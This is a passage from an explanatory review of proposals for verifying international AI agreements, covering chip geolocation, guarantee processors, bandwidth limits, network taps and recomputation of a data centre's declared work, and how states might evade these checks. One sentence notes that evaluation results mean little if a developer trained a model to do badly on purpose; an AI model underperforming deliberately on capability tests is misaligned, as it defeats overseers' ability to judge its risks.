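Asher Brass and Onni Aarne of IAPS studied a more modest check in 2024, which establishes only where a chip is. A landmark server at a known location sends the chip an unpredictable message. The chip signs it with a private key that no other chip has and sends it back, and the server measures how long this took. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives after time t, the chip's distance d from the server satisfies

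d ≤ c × t / 2,

where c is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres per second. Dividing by two allows for the journey out and back.

Suppose an exporter has sold chips to a data centre in Singapore, and a landmark server there receives a chip's reply after 5 milliseconds. Light travels about 300,000 kilometres per second, so the chip is at most 300,000 × 0.005 / 2 = 750 kilometres away. It cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, because even light would need about 17 milliseconds for the round trip. Each landmark's measurement places the chip within a circle, and the chip must be where the circles overlap.

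A slow reply narrows down a chip's location much less. If the reply takes 30 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 4,500 kilometres away, a range that includes much of China, although the delay may only be due to network congestion. A regulator could treat every slow reply as suspicious, but this would trouble honest owners. It could also estimate distances from typical internet speeds, which gives tighter results but is easier to cheat. Suppose the regulator assumes 60 kilometres of distance for each millisecond of delay. A signal in a direct private fibre can travel about 100 kilometres and back in a millisecond, so a chip 1,000 kilometres away would reply in 10 milliseconds and appear to be only 600 kilometres away.

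The method fails if the owner can copy the chip's private key to a different chip, which could then answer from Singapore while the original works elsewhere. Brass and Aarne nevertheless thought that a software version would soon be feasible on existing types of chip. Ansari reports that they estimated a network of several dozen landmark servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. That is cheap for an export control, but the method does not reveal what a chip is computing.

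### A second processor that vouches for the first

In *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2024), Petrie, Aarne and colleagues proposed FlexHEG, a design that would cover both. They expanded it in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), the first of three reports for ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research.

A FlexHEG device pairs the AI chip with a guarantee processor. All data and instructions entering or leaving the chip pass through this processor, which can encrypt and sign whatever leaves. A tamper-proof enclosure surrounds both. If someone tries to break in, the device erases its secret keys and can no longer sign claims. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) adds that the guarantee processor needs a reliable clock, for rules that depend on time, and a secure source of random numbers.

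To certify that a model's training stayed below a limit of X operations, the devices would do the following:

1. Each guarantee processor counts the operations that its chip contributes and signs the result.
2. The processors confirm one another's identities and add up their counts, taking care to include each operation only once.
3. They issue a signed statement that the total is below X, without revealing the total or how the training worked.

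The same equipment could certify that a particular set of devices had never trained a model above the limit. It could also report that a model had scored below some level in a test of dangerous capabilities, or keep a model encrypted except on approved devices. A state could use such encryption to show that its civilian AI systems ran only in known civilian data centres. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) see the design's most distinctive advantages in agreements between states.

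Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that no device can certify what people intend to do with a computation's result. A program that searches for flaws in software performs the same computation whether its owner wants to repair or exploit them. Test results are also of little use if the developer has trained the model to do badly on purpose, which is very difficult to rule out without exposing the training.

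The system does not physically prevent a country with its own factories from leaving an agreement and making ordinary chips again. Petrie and colleagues used a simple game-theory model to work out when a state would do better by staying. In the model, the agreement holds if early detection keeps a defector's chance of winning the race at 75 per cent or less, an uncontrolled race carries at least a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, and winning is at most about 1.5 times as good as the existing balance of power. As a rough check, if staying is worth 1, and losing and catastrophe are both worth 0, leaving at those limits is worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.01, which is close to break-even. If faster detection cut the chance of winning to 50 per cent, leaving would be worth only about 0.68. But these values are guesses, and a government that cared more about winning could decide that leaving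 is better.

### What the August 2024 workshop left open

O'Gara and colleagues examined four mechanisms. For each one, they asked what already existed, how an attacker might defeat it and what researchers still had to find out.

| Mechanism | What already exists | A likely attack | An open question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiable training and inference: the chip signs measurements of its work | Protected areas in some chips | Alter the meter, disguise the work or divide it among several data centres | Which measurements still identify AI work when the owner tries to disguise it? |
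| Verifiable cluster configuration: a verifier can confirm, or limit, how many chips work together | Management software, and encryption hardware for some connections | Use a few altered devices to pass training updates between separate groups | Can a regulator change the limit remotely without giving attackers a way in? |
| Location verification | Signal-delay methods for other devices | Copy the chip's key, or use an unusually fast connection | How accurate is it near countries under export controls? |
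| Offline licensing | Start-up checks that reject unauthorised firmware, and Intel's paid licences | Alter the meter, or block the slowdown | How can an issuer manage licences for hundreds of thousands of chips? |

All four need protection from the chip's owner, which is an unusual requirement. Much of the research on secure hardware concerns small, low-power devices such as smart cards, but an AI chip draws hundreds of watts, and any enclosure must let the heat out. False alarms could also interrupt training or destroy expensive chips. If one enclosure in a thousand wrongly reported a break-in each month (a hypothetical rate), a cluster of 10,000 chips would have ten false alarms a month.

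O'Gara and colleagues favoured methods that engineers could add to existing chips, because changes to a chip's design could take several years to reach production.

### Objections and replies

The most obvious objection is the delay. Ansari cites the CNAS report's estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop the full set of features, and wide deployment another four years. Work that began in January 2024 would therefore finish between mid-2029 and early 2032, and factories would keep producing chips without the features in the meantime.

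Proponents reply that AI chips have short working lives (about three years, according to O'Gara and colleagues) and that some checks need only new firmware. Petrie and colleagues suggest starting with seals, cameras and modified network cards. These measures would save time but provide less physical security than rival states would want.

Rival states such as China and the United States might also suspect hidden functions in chips designed by each other's companies. Petrie and colleagues propose publishing the designs and source code, explaining each decision to the other side's experts, having both sides monitor production, and taking apart a sample of finished chips to check whether they match the designs.

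These steps address what Ansari considers the more serious threat from states, a hidden flaw added during design or manufacture that ends up in every chip. Opening and altering thousands of chips one at a time would be economically implausible. Any random sample of chips will contain such a flaw, but the examiners still have to recognise it. O'Gara and colleagues warn that the growing complexity of chips makes hidden circuits harder to find. Petrie and colleagues accept that the first version would not be entirely trustworthy and would back it up with inspections, whistleblowers and intelligence.

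Whoever controls the licences or updates could also abuse that power. O'Gara and colleagues recall the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in the 1990s for telephones and other communications equipment. It gave government agencies a way to listen to encrypted calls, and concerns about privacy and technical weaknesses kept it from wide use.

Petrie and colleagues reply that a FlexHEG device can be limited to verifying claims, in which case it gives governments no new means of coercion. If states do want enforcement, they could require several major powers to approve every rule. The circuits that respond to tampering would be separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody could trigger them remotely.

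That last safeguard is incomplete. In one version of the design, the guarantee processor blocks the chip unless it receives a firmware update about every three months, so whoever signs the updates could shut down a country's chips by withholding updates. Sharing the power to disable chips would reduce this danger, but Ansari finds that proposals for doing so remain concepts without detailed designs.

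### Where the chip proposals stand in late 2026

In April 2026 Ansari sorted 20 mechanisms by how close they were to use. Physical inspections and export controls are available now. Software for checking location needs engineering but no fundamental research. Meters inside chips, FlexHEG and off-switches still need research and development, and a system that starts a training run only after several governments have signed is speculative. So the methods that offer rival states the most assurance are mostly not yet deployable. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for operations and data transfers, which offer a partial shortcut. But Nvidia built them for debugging and the firmware can access them, so Ansari considers them the weakest option against a determined owner.

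Rules about chip design may also become harder to impose over time. They are practical while a handful of companies make nearly all advanced chips, but China is investing heavily in its own chip industry. Ansari expects the opportunity to impose such rules to last about as long as it takes to develop the checks.

US policy has created less demand for FlexHEG than its designers hoped. They had counted on the AI Diffusion Framework, a January 2025 export rule that required strict security at some foreign data centres, but the US Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule. That same month, members of both houses of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require location verification for advanced AI chips before export, starting within 180 days of the bill becoming law. The bill is meant to stop smuggling, so even full compliance would not give a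 treaty verifier evidence of what the chips had computed. Researchers who wanted that evidence sooner turned to devices outside the chip, which could work with hardware already in place.

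## The three overviews of 2024 and 2025

Most of the 2024 proposals dealt with one device or one kind of evidence. Three long overviews then covered how these might be combined into a system that the United States and China could use to check each other. MIRI published its overview in November 2024, and Oxford and RAND published theirs in July 2025. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites these three and Wasil and colleagues' list of methods as the literature that proposes concrete measures.

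All three overviews assume that a state will cheat if it can, and all concentrate on chips. But MIRI's starts from policy goals, Oxford's from types of agreement, and RAND's from the facts that must hold if nobody is cheating.

### MIRI's three goals

Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart drew on published research and discussions with experts for *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They worked through three goals that an agreement might have:

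- finding out where AI chips are;
- checking that known chips are not taking part in a large training run;
- checking that the results of a model evaluation are authentic.

They chose these goals because they bring out the range of methods, and they do not claim that an agreement should adopt them.

Scher and Thiergart imagine a government that has the chips in its own buildings and can spend billions of dollars on evading the checks. Many cheap tests fail against such an opponent. In the overview's example, chips average 40 per cent of their maximum output in training and 20 per cent in inference. A verifier could look for the difference in the power readings, but the state could slow its training until the readings matched. The training would take twice as long, which a state that badly wanted the model might accept. Scher and Thiergart would like checks that make a forbidden training run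 take more than 100 times as long.

The overviews' most useful finding for a government that needs verification soon is that access can often replace technology. Inspectors could count chips and install cameras immediately, whereas chips that securely report their own location were at least two years away. Inspectors could also read the code that a cluster runs instead of waiting for a device that checks it confidentially, but that code is among the things a state most wants to keep secret.

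As a compromise, inspectors could see the code for a limited time. They would confirm that the chips are running an approved job, record the power draw and network traffic, and afterwards check only that the readings stay close to that record. Each new kind of job would require another look at the code. To prevent leaks, the inspectors might have to live on the site, with limited contact with home, until the secrets were out of date. The studies that Scher and Thiergart cite could tell workloads apart from such readings, but nobody was trying to fool the classifier.

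A verifier evaluating a model must know that it is the same model that is in use. During the test, a protected part of the chip could compute and sign a hash (a short fingerprint) of the model's weights and code. The verifier could then compare this with the hash from the deployed system. Scher and Thiergart considered the problem nearly solved in theory, but doubted that existing chips would withstand an attack by a state. Matching hashes also would not make up for a poor test.

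The overview gives a rough development time for each mechanism. Chip registries, inspections, cameras, interviews and whistleblower programmes could be ready in less than a year. Locating chips by signal delay would take two to four years, recomputation one to five, and FlexHEG devices two to five. The overview estimates "1–100? years" for training models to refuse to help a government break a treaty.

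Six items need work long before anyone signs a treaty: FlexHEG devices, a data centre that both sides trust, tracking of existing chips, tracking of the chip supply chain, chips that can run models but not train them, and security that keeps model weights in known places. If weights spread, a verifier may never again know everywhere the model is running.

### Slowing training by limiting bandwidth

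Scher and Thiergart worked out the details of one neglected option, limiting the bandwidth (the amount of data a connection can carry per second) between groups of chips. Their proposal builds on the fixed set, the design in which chips communicate quickly only within their own group. But it puts the limit in the network equipment, so it would also work with chips already in use. Inspectors and cameras would confirm that the equipment stays in place, and no outsider would need to see code or weights.

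The limit relies on a difference between training and inference. In a common way of training a large model, each group of chips, or pod, holds a copy of the model and works on its own share of the data. After each batch, the pod computes a gradient, a set of numbers, one per weight, that shows how to adjust the model. The pods must combine their gradients before they continue. A pod running inference exchanges only tokens, the pieces of words that make up prompts and answers.

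The worked example uses Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta language model with 405 billion weights:

1. A pod of 128 H100 chips needs about 6.2 seconds to process a batch.
2. At two bytes per weight, the gradients come to about 810 gigabytes. The pod must therefore send about 810 / 6.2 = 131 gigabytes per second, and receive as much.
3. In inference, the same pod reads about 40,000 tokens per second. At 17 bits per token, that is 85 kilobytes per second.

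Training thus needs about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth as inference. Methods for training across scattered sites narrow the gap. Scher and Thiergart estimate from published experiments that pods could exchange gradients 100 times less often and compress them 100-fold, which reduces the requirement to about 13 megabytes per second. They suggest a limit of 125 kilobytes per second, which is enough for inference but about 100 times too slow for this kind of training. An exchange that should finish in just over ten minutes would take 18 hours.

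The US proposal for fixed sets would have allowed one gigabyte per second, 8,000 times the MIRI limit. An update that took 20 seconds under the US proposal would take about 44 hours under the MIRI limit.

A limit this strict also hinders permitted work. Loading the full Llama model into a pod would take about 75 days, so the equipment would need a switch that occasionally restores full speed, perhaps every 48 hours. A cheat could exchange gradients during these full-speed periods. But a pod could process about 28,000 batches between them, and in an experiment with a 1.1-billion-weight model, results were already worse when the pods waited 500 steps between exchanges.

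A cheat could also divide the model itself, so that each pod holds some of its layers and passes intermediate results to the next pod. This takes much less communication. Even allowing for a 100-fold gain from compression and similar tricks, Scher and Thiergart calculate that 128 pods would process only about 1,250 tokens per second, roughly 1/2,000 of the rate at which Meta trained Llama.

The limit might rule out producing images or video. Someone could also hide a radio transmitter inside a pod, so each pod might need a metal enclosure that blocks signals. Changes in training pose a more serious problem. Scher and Thiergart warned that the limit could lose its effect if most of the computing in a training run went into producing material for the model to learn from. Reinforcement learning, which relies heavily on inference, uses computing this way. The pods would still need new copies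 of the weights from time to time, but these could enter during the scheduled openings.

The overview's summary of mechanisms gives a development time of less than one year for bandwidth limits, but its detailed discussion gives less than two years, which gives an idea of how rough all its estimates are.

### Oxford's pessimistic assumptions

Harack and colleagues asked which kinds of agreement states could verify. They planned for difficult conditions: training spread across many small sites, treaties that extend to secret military and intelligence work, and better algorithms that quickly increase what a given amount of compute can do. A method that works under these conditions should also work under easier ones. The researchers rated one or two examples from each of five families of agreement.

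| Example of an agreement | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender can tolerate the risk of misuse | The same |
| Share AI chips | Yes, if the sender can tolerate the risk of misuse | The same |
| Pool resources for an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to emergencies in computing | No | Maybe |
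| Regulate what data centres compute | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

Harack and colleagues conclude that states could verify many AI agreements today. These are agreements to share or pool something, and they resemble older deals on matters such as civilian nuclear energy. Most of AI verification is about rules on what data centres compute, which Harack and colleagues rate "No" for whether states could verify them today.

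Their route to a "Yes" is for engineers to install narrow-purpose verification hardware in data centres and for the states to set up a mutually verified data centre to run confidential calculations. A device with few functions is easier for both sides to examine than an AI chip. The co-authors think that a few years of intense work could make such checks possible at scale, but their rating for five years ahead applies only if states make the effort.

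Baker and colleagues describe how two rivals might share such a place, which they call a trusted cluster. The verifier supplies, guards and operates the chips, so it can rely on the results. The prover controls the surrounding room. It can block wired and radio communication, stop anyone carrying out a storage device, and let only an agreed amount of information leave, such as "pass" or "fail". Bribery could still defeat these precautions, but a state already runs that risk in its own data centres.

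Verifying AI in weapons remains difficult for both technical and political reasons. Inspectors can attach equipment to a data centre and return to it later, but a drone carries its chips with it and has to keep working when it is out of contact with any verifier. Few militaries would let a rival examine how their drones select targets.

### RAND's four subgoals

Baker and colleagues adapted an IAEA framework to AI, using a literature review and 18 expert interviews. They wanted a set of claims that, if all true, would mean the state could not have used large-scale compute to break the rules. They call the task of checking each claim a subgoal.

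- **1A:** The state really did the work it declared, in the way it declared. Logging a training job as inference would violate this.
- **1B:** The declared work obeys the rules. A state might honestly declare that it has deployed a model and hope nobody notices that the model lacks a required approval.
- **2A:** The state did no other large-scale work on its declared clusters.
- **2B:** The state has no undeclared clusters large enough to break the rules.

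A state could split a violation between a known cluster and a hidden site, so Baker and colleagues suggest setting the threshold for each part of the check at half the amount that would break the agreement. This catches split violations, but the verifier has to be able to detect smaller amounts.

Subgoal 2A is also harder than adding up chip-hours. Chips often discard intermediate results to save memory and calculate them again later. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a training run declared at 10²⁵ operations for which the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. A verifier cannot tell from the total alone whether the extra operations were repeated calculations or a second, secret job.

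### Six layers of checks

Baker and colleagues define a layer as a group of similar methods that could achieve all four subgoals without the other layers. They propose one layer inside the chips, two that use attached devices and three that depend on people.

| Layer | What it would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Make chips sign records of the code, data and models they use | Flaws in the chips, and suppliers that the verifier does not trust |
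| Network taps | Record data passing between chips, for comparison with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chips |
| Analog sensors | Measure power draw and similar signals to estimate how much work the chips did, while recomputation checks what the work was | Hard to predict what honest work should look like on the sensors |
| Whistleblower programmes | Encourage and protect staff who report violations | A violation may need only a few loyal people |
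| Interviews | Look for contradictions in what staff tell inspectors | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Gather evidence through human sources, intercepted signals and cyber operations | Third parties cannot easily check the evidence |

Security features in the chips would give the clearest view of what the chips do, but Baker and colleagues doubt that current ones would resist attack. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security component that had a high security certification. For 2024, Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities across its security technologies and those of its rival AMD. A flaw in a chip's circuits usually can't be repaired after manufacture, and replacing four million H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

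Taps and sensors avoid the worst of this because engineers can design them for security alone and fit some versions to chips that are themselves insecure. But a monitoring device in a rival's data centre could hide equipment for spying or sabotage. Baker and colleagues propose much the same remedies as for suspect chips: using open designs and taking apart a random sample. The prover would also keep the devices off the internet.

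### What independence is worth

Extra layers help most when they fail independently, as with the outside methods for finding a hidden site. If three independent layers each had a 70 per cent chance of catching a violation (an invented figure), the chance that at least one of them would catch it would be 1 − 0.3³, or about 97 per cent.

Now suppose that all three send their data to the same trusted cluster, and that there is a 20 per cent chance that the state has secretly gained control of it. If so, every layer fails. If not, let each layer catch the violation with probability 0.875, so that its overall chance is still 0.8 × 0.875, or 70 per cent. The chance that at least one layer catches the violation is now

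0.8 × (1 − 0.125³) ≈ 0.80.

The second and third layers together add only ten percentage points, and a hundred more layers could not raise the figure above 80 per cent. Protecting the cluster would help more than adding another layer.

Baker and colleagues describe their six layers as largely independent, but their own account includes some dependencies. Taps and sensors may both need trusted clusters to analyse their data. Chips that block forbidden work could make a hidden cluster useless, but only if someone has first found the factories, and perhaps the older clusters, by other means.

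### Evidence from people

Whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work need no new technology, so a verifier could use them while engineers are still developing other methods. They can also reveal breaches of loosely worded promises, which sensors cannot measure. Scher and Thiergart suggest offering asylum to whistleblowers, setting up reporting channels that can withstand state surveillance, and interviewing staff in neutral places. They would also track the hundreds or thousands of experts able to contribute to advanced AI or chip production, to check that none has moved to a secret project. Baker and colleagues would keep whistleblowers' reports confidential and limit them to violations of the agreement. They note that better lie detection might make interviews more useful, but that governments could abuse it.

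The value of these methods depends on how many people must know about a violation. If 200 people know and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it within a year (again an invented figure), the chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87 per cent. If only 20 people know, the chance falls to 18 per cent. A state would also choose those 20 for their loyalty, which would weaken all three personnel layers, because loyal staff are less likely to report a violation, cooperate with interviewers or help foreign spies.

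The overviews differ on how much to rely on people. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblowers and interviews to be effective, while Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear. Neither group has data on how often these methods would expose a government determined to hide violations.

A tip or a contradiction in an interview is often ambiguous. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier first ask for clarification, then investigate more closely, and then demand more intrusive checks at particular sites. If doubts remain, the verifier could demand that the cluster be temporarily paused or impose partial penalties.

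### The research they ask for

RAND's list of research challenges is the most detailed of the three and concentrates on the layers that need engineering:

- **Chip features:** Identify the code a chip runs even if the owner disguises it. Check whether a scanned chip matches its design files. Develop open, thoroughly tested security designs and get them into leading AI chips.
- **Network taps:** Build suitable taps and small trusted clusters. Use the recorded data to show that a cluster ran only what the state declared.
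- **Analog sensors:** Detect false records that would pass partial recomputation. Predict how fast an honest job should run and how much power it should draw. Build the sensors and tamper-proof enclosures.
- **All layers:** Fund the research, run pilot programmes and pay people to try to defeat the designs.

Baker and colleagues left the personnel layers off this list, partly because their own research was unclassified.

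| | Scher and Thiergart | Harack and colleagues | Baker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims covered | Where chips are, that known chips did no large training run, and that evaluations are authentic | Compliance with agreements to share, pool, prepare for emergencies or regulate | Compliance with rules on the models, data and code of large-scale AI |
| Trust in AI chips | Low: existing chips are probably insecure against a state | Adds separate, narrow-purpose hardware | Low for now: prefer attached devices until chips improve |
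| Time to readiness | Under a year for inspections and personnel methods, and often one to five years for technical ones | A few years of serious effort for rules on data centres | No estimate in years, but personnel methods could start first |
| Top priorities | The six items that need an early start, including trusted data centres and chip tracking | Verification hardware and a mutually verified data centre | Secure chip designs, taps, sensors, trusted clusters and ways to analyse the data |

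All three overviews call for a computing facility that both rivals can trust and for verification hardware that is separate from the main chip. This agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it looks, because Scher and Miles Brundage, a co-author of the RAND overview, also worked on the Oxford report. The time estimates are harder to compare because MIRI's are for single mechanisms, while Oxford's is for rules that would need several mechanisms working together.

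### Which problems get few answers

Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, compared eight proposals in July 2026, including the three overviews. They sorted the proposed policies by the problem each would solve and found 15 kinds for keeping monitored chips from being used to break the rules, 11 for stopping new chips from reaching unmonitored sites, and 8 for finding chips that are already hidden. Two of the eight proposals include no policies for finding hidden chips.

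These totals depend partly on the grouping, since Koopmanschap and Barten count visual and infrared satellite surveillance as one kind. A long list of policies also may not include any that work. But RAND's research list has the same imbalance, with nearly every item concerning a cluster that the verifier already knows about. RAND's subgoals 1A, 1B and 2A get most of the attention, while 2B gets less.

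Koopmanschap and Barten then asked how well each solution would work if a violation needed fewer chips. They expect the search for hidden sites to fail first. If nobody tries to conceal it, a site with the equivalent of 10,000 H100 chips is mostly detectable, because its large cooling plant looks out of place on a small building. With 1,000 chips, a site can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. The figure of 10,000 rests on a single study of satellite images, and intelligence agencies may do better. But a state that tries to hide its sites might conceal even 100,000 chips, though with difficulty.

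Better algorithms make these numbers more worrying. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year, so a model that needed 10,000 chips in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 in 2024. Satellites can usually find a forbidden project of the first size but probably not one of the second. One of the eight proposals, a draft treaty, would monitor clusters as small as 16 H100s, which none of the physical search methods can find.

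Records of chip sales might help where satellites do not. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data from the research organisation Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. It identified the buildings for only 15 per cent of the total, although it was looking only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could trace many of the remaining chips, but that about a million might still be unaccounted for.

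They consider the other two problems solvable now, but through the drastic last resorts of switching off a monitored data centre or halting the production of new chips. Switching off a cluster prevents forbidden training, but a state that wants to prove it ran only inference needs the cluster to stay on. So this part of their assessment does not show that the confidential checks in the three overviews would work.

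Koopmanschap and Barten also do not conclude that all researchers should turn to hidden sites, since progress there may be harder than on the other problems. If reliable tracking of new chips began when an agreement took effect, the verifier would have to search only for chips made earlier. Until tracking begins, every year of production adds to the number of chips the verifier would have to find.

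## Early 2026: recording a data centre's traffic and rerunning its work

The overviews of 2024 and 2025 proposed more methods than the field had people to develop. Early in 2026, no later than mid-April, about 40 people met for two days in Berkeley, California, to work out what to build first. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, initiated the workshop. Independent researchers took part, along with staff from companies, think tanks, universities and nonprofits. According to Naci Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, a participant's account from the following week, they mostly agreed on a first system:

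- The prover declares its workloads.
- The verifier checks the declarations with devices outside the AI chips, which engineers can add to existing data centres.
- A separate verification cluster analyses the evidence, and only a small, agreed amount of data can leave it.

The system should work between great powers even if neither trusts the other's chips. Of RAND's six layers, it relies most on network taps, and it does not depend on AI chips becoming secure first. Interest in engineering work grew at the workshop partly because a small demonstration built from ordinary commercial parts could closely resemble what a treaty would need.

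Participants disagreed about how much a working system would influence governments. Some pointed out that the usual argument against slowing down is that a rival would not do the same, and that verification would directly address this objection. Others thought governments currently expect the gains from moving fast to outweigh the risks, and that being able to check a rival would not change this by itself.

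The choice of hardware also remained open. Smart network cards are easier to experiment with, while FPGAs (chips whose circuits an engineer can configure after manufacture) offer better security. Participants found a possible conflict with Security Level 5, a proposed standard of protection against the most capable states, because its requirements for encrypted traffic could interfere with a tap. They also discussed when and how to involve Chinese researchers. They had found almost nobody in China who works on verifying AI treaties, which is a weakness because China would have to trust the system.

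### Evidence about every run of a model

Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* then set out a more detailed design. It is a working paper from MIRI and invites specialists to point out mistakes. The equipment should cost less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent. Installation should take weeks or months.

Cankaya's most demanding requirement is evidence that identifies every run of a model. Totals, such as the amount of compute used for training, would be easier to collect, but they are little help in checking compliance with the rules that states might want, such as required approval for each model or a ban on using AI in covert influence campaigns. The hardest violation to catch would be an approved model doing forbidden work, because that work uses the same chips and weights as permitted work. Cankaya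 reasons that a system able to detect this could also detect an unapproved model or a secret training run, but asks readers whether the goal is too ambitious. A verifier would need much less evidence to confirm that a cluster ran only inference.

Each side would use its own computers and check the other's results, so the design needs no processor that both sides must trust. Researchers in nuclear arms control have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides can trust, and Cankaya reports that they succeeded only with extremely simple chips. The parts of this design that both sides must trust contain no computing logic. An optical splitter, for example, can consist of two glass fibres fused together, so that light entering one continues along both. An inspector can examine it under a microscope.

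### What a hash commits the prover to

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, a June 2026 paper by Cankaya and four co-authors, describes the recording equipment. Its Secure Gateway Device would sit between the point where a data centre decrypts incoming traffic and the internal network that carries it to the chips. All traffic entering or leaving the cluster would pass through the device.

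An ordinary tap only copies data, but this device also alters some of the traffic. Data travels in packets, each with a header containing fields that the sender can fill in freely. A prover could hide messages there, so the device overwrites these fields with random numbers. Both sides contribute to the random numbers so that neither can choose them. The device also releases packets on a fixed schedule so that the prover can't use their timing to send a message.

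It then computes a 256-bit hash of the contents of each group of packets, which serves as a cryptographic commitment. Changing one character of the traffic would change the hash completely, and nobody knows a practical way to find other data with the same hash, so the prover cannot later swap the traffic for a more innocent-looking version.

The hash commits the prover only to which data crossed the cable. If a state sends out the results of a secret job and labels them as a chatbot's answers, the hash will still match. The verifier has to rerun the declared model to find out whether it produces those answers.

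A hash also keeps data secret only if the data is hard to guess. Many AI services send an answer one token at a time, each in the same standard message. If every message had its own hash, the verifier could hash all of the roughly 200,000 possible tokens and find the one that matches. The co-authors suggest sending at least ten tokens per message or computing each hash over many packets.

Suppose both sides agree on one hash for every 150 packets, and each packet contains one token. The cluster sends an answer of 120 tokens, followed by one of 70. The first hash covers the whole first answer and 30 tokens of the second, and the next hash begins with the remaining 40. If the verifier selects the first hash, the prover must produce both requests and the parts of both answers that the hash covers. Grouping more packets under each hash reduces the number of hashes to store, but each check takes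 more computation.

### One request from arrival to verdict

Imagine that someone asks a model in the monitored cluster to summarise a contract. Under Cankaya's design, the following happens while the cluster is working:

1. The request passes through the tap and reaches the chips. The model writes a summary, which leaves along the same cable. The tap does not single out this exchange from the other users' requests, file transfers and maintenance traffic around it.
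2. The tap hashes the traffic in groups of packets and sends the hashes out along an optical fibre.
3. A splitter gives both sides a copy of the hashes, and each side notes when they arrive. The tap sends no timestamps of its own, because it could hide information in their last digits.
4. The prover computes the same hashes from its own copy of the traffic. This confirms that the verifier's device has sent nothing else.
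5. The prover stores the traffic, or whatever it needs to recreate it. It also writes a manifest, a list that links each group of hashes to a declared job, such as the answer to this request.

The check may come much later:

1. The verifier draws some hashes at random, including one from the contract summary, and sends its selection to the verification cluster through a one-way link.
2. The prover gives the cluster the stored traffic, the relevant part of the manifest and the details needed to repeat the job.
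3. Computers in the cluster hash the stored traffic and compare the result with the hash on record. They then reassemble the request and the summary.
4. They rerun the model on the request and compare its output with the recorded summary.
5. Software checks the job against the treaty. It might confirm that the job was inference, that the model had approval and that the summary served no forbidden purpose.
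6. The computers compare their verdicts. If they agree that nothing is wrong, they might release only the hashes they examined.

The prover fails at once if it cannot produce traffic that matches the hash. If the traffic matches but the rerun gives a different summary, the prover may have lied about the job, or the equipment may have malfunctioned. If the computers produce different results, they release no verdict, and the discrepancy leads to an investigation.

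A mismatch does not show whether anyone cheated. A cosmic ray can flip a bit in memory, and checking software can misjudge an unusual case. If the prover can blame every mismatch on a malfunction, the checks deter very little. Cankaya wants tests that establish what normally causes false alarms, and an agreed procedure for deciding whether a mismatch was an error or malicious. The working paper does not specify how that procedure would work.

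### Three sets of computers in one guarded place

The verification cluster handles the prover's most sensitive data, including model weights and users' messages. Cankaya would put it inside the prover's facility, so that this data never leaves, even in encrypted form. The cluster would contain at least three small groups of computers, including one that the prover trusts, one that the verifier trusts and one that a third party trusts. Each group would receive the same data, and no result could leave until the prover had compared it with the output of its own machines.

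This differs from RAND's trusted cluster, where the verifier supplies all the chips. Using three groups reduces the risk that one compromised machine will spoil every check, provided the groups do not share the same flaw. They would need different suppliers and as little common software as possible.

Rerunning a large model takes fast AI chips, which are too complex for anyone to trust fully. Each side would therefore pair them with a much simpler computer that it trusts. The simple computer sends the fast chips the request but not the recorded answer, so a compromised chip cannot pass the test by copying it. The simple computer then compares the chips' output with the recorded answer.

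A monitoring device in the prover's cluster could still leak one bit of information to the verifier if it were designed to fail as a signal, so the two sides would have to agree on how many faults to tolerate.

### What the recording would take

Cankaya and the co-authors of the June paper worked out an upper limit for storage. They assumed a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia chips, each producing 2,000 tokens per second, with each token in its own 200-byte message. The outgoing traffic is

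100,000 × 2,000 × 200 bytes = 40 gigabytes per second,

or about 1,260 petabytes a year. Hard drives to hold it would cost about €22.5 million, which they estimate is less than 1 per cent of what such a data centre costs. Putting several tokens in each message, or storing only the tokens and recreating the rest, could reduce the amount of data by several orders of magnitude.

The estimate covers only the answers the cluster sends to customers. Other traffic crosses the cable too, and researchers do not yet know how much there is or how much of it a verifier could account for by rerunning declared work. Cankaya assumes in his cost estimate for taps that total traffic is no more than 100 times the volume of requests and answers.

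Similar equipment already works at high speed. The German stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse uses 60 devices to copy and timestamp trading traffic in Frankfurt. Unlike an exchange, though, a state under inspection may want to corrupt the record. Nobody had built the Secure Gateway Device when *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* appeared. The co-authors' software simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, whereas a typical connection at a data centre's edge runs at 100 gigabits per second. They expected a small team of engineers to need a few months for a demonstration. Amodo has since been building a pilot that combines taps and recomputation on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips.

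### Why the same model can give different answers

Rerunning a model does not always reproduce its answer. A language model scores every possible next token, and the software usually chooses among the high-scoring ones partly at random. The random numbers come from a generator that starts from a number called the seed, so a verifier who knows the seed can repeat the choices.

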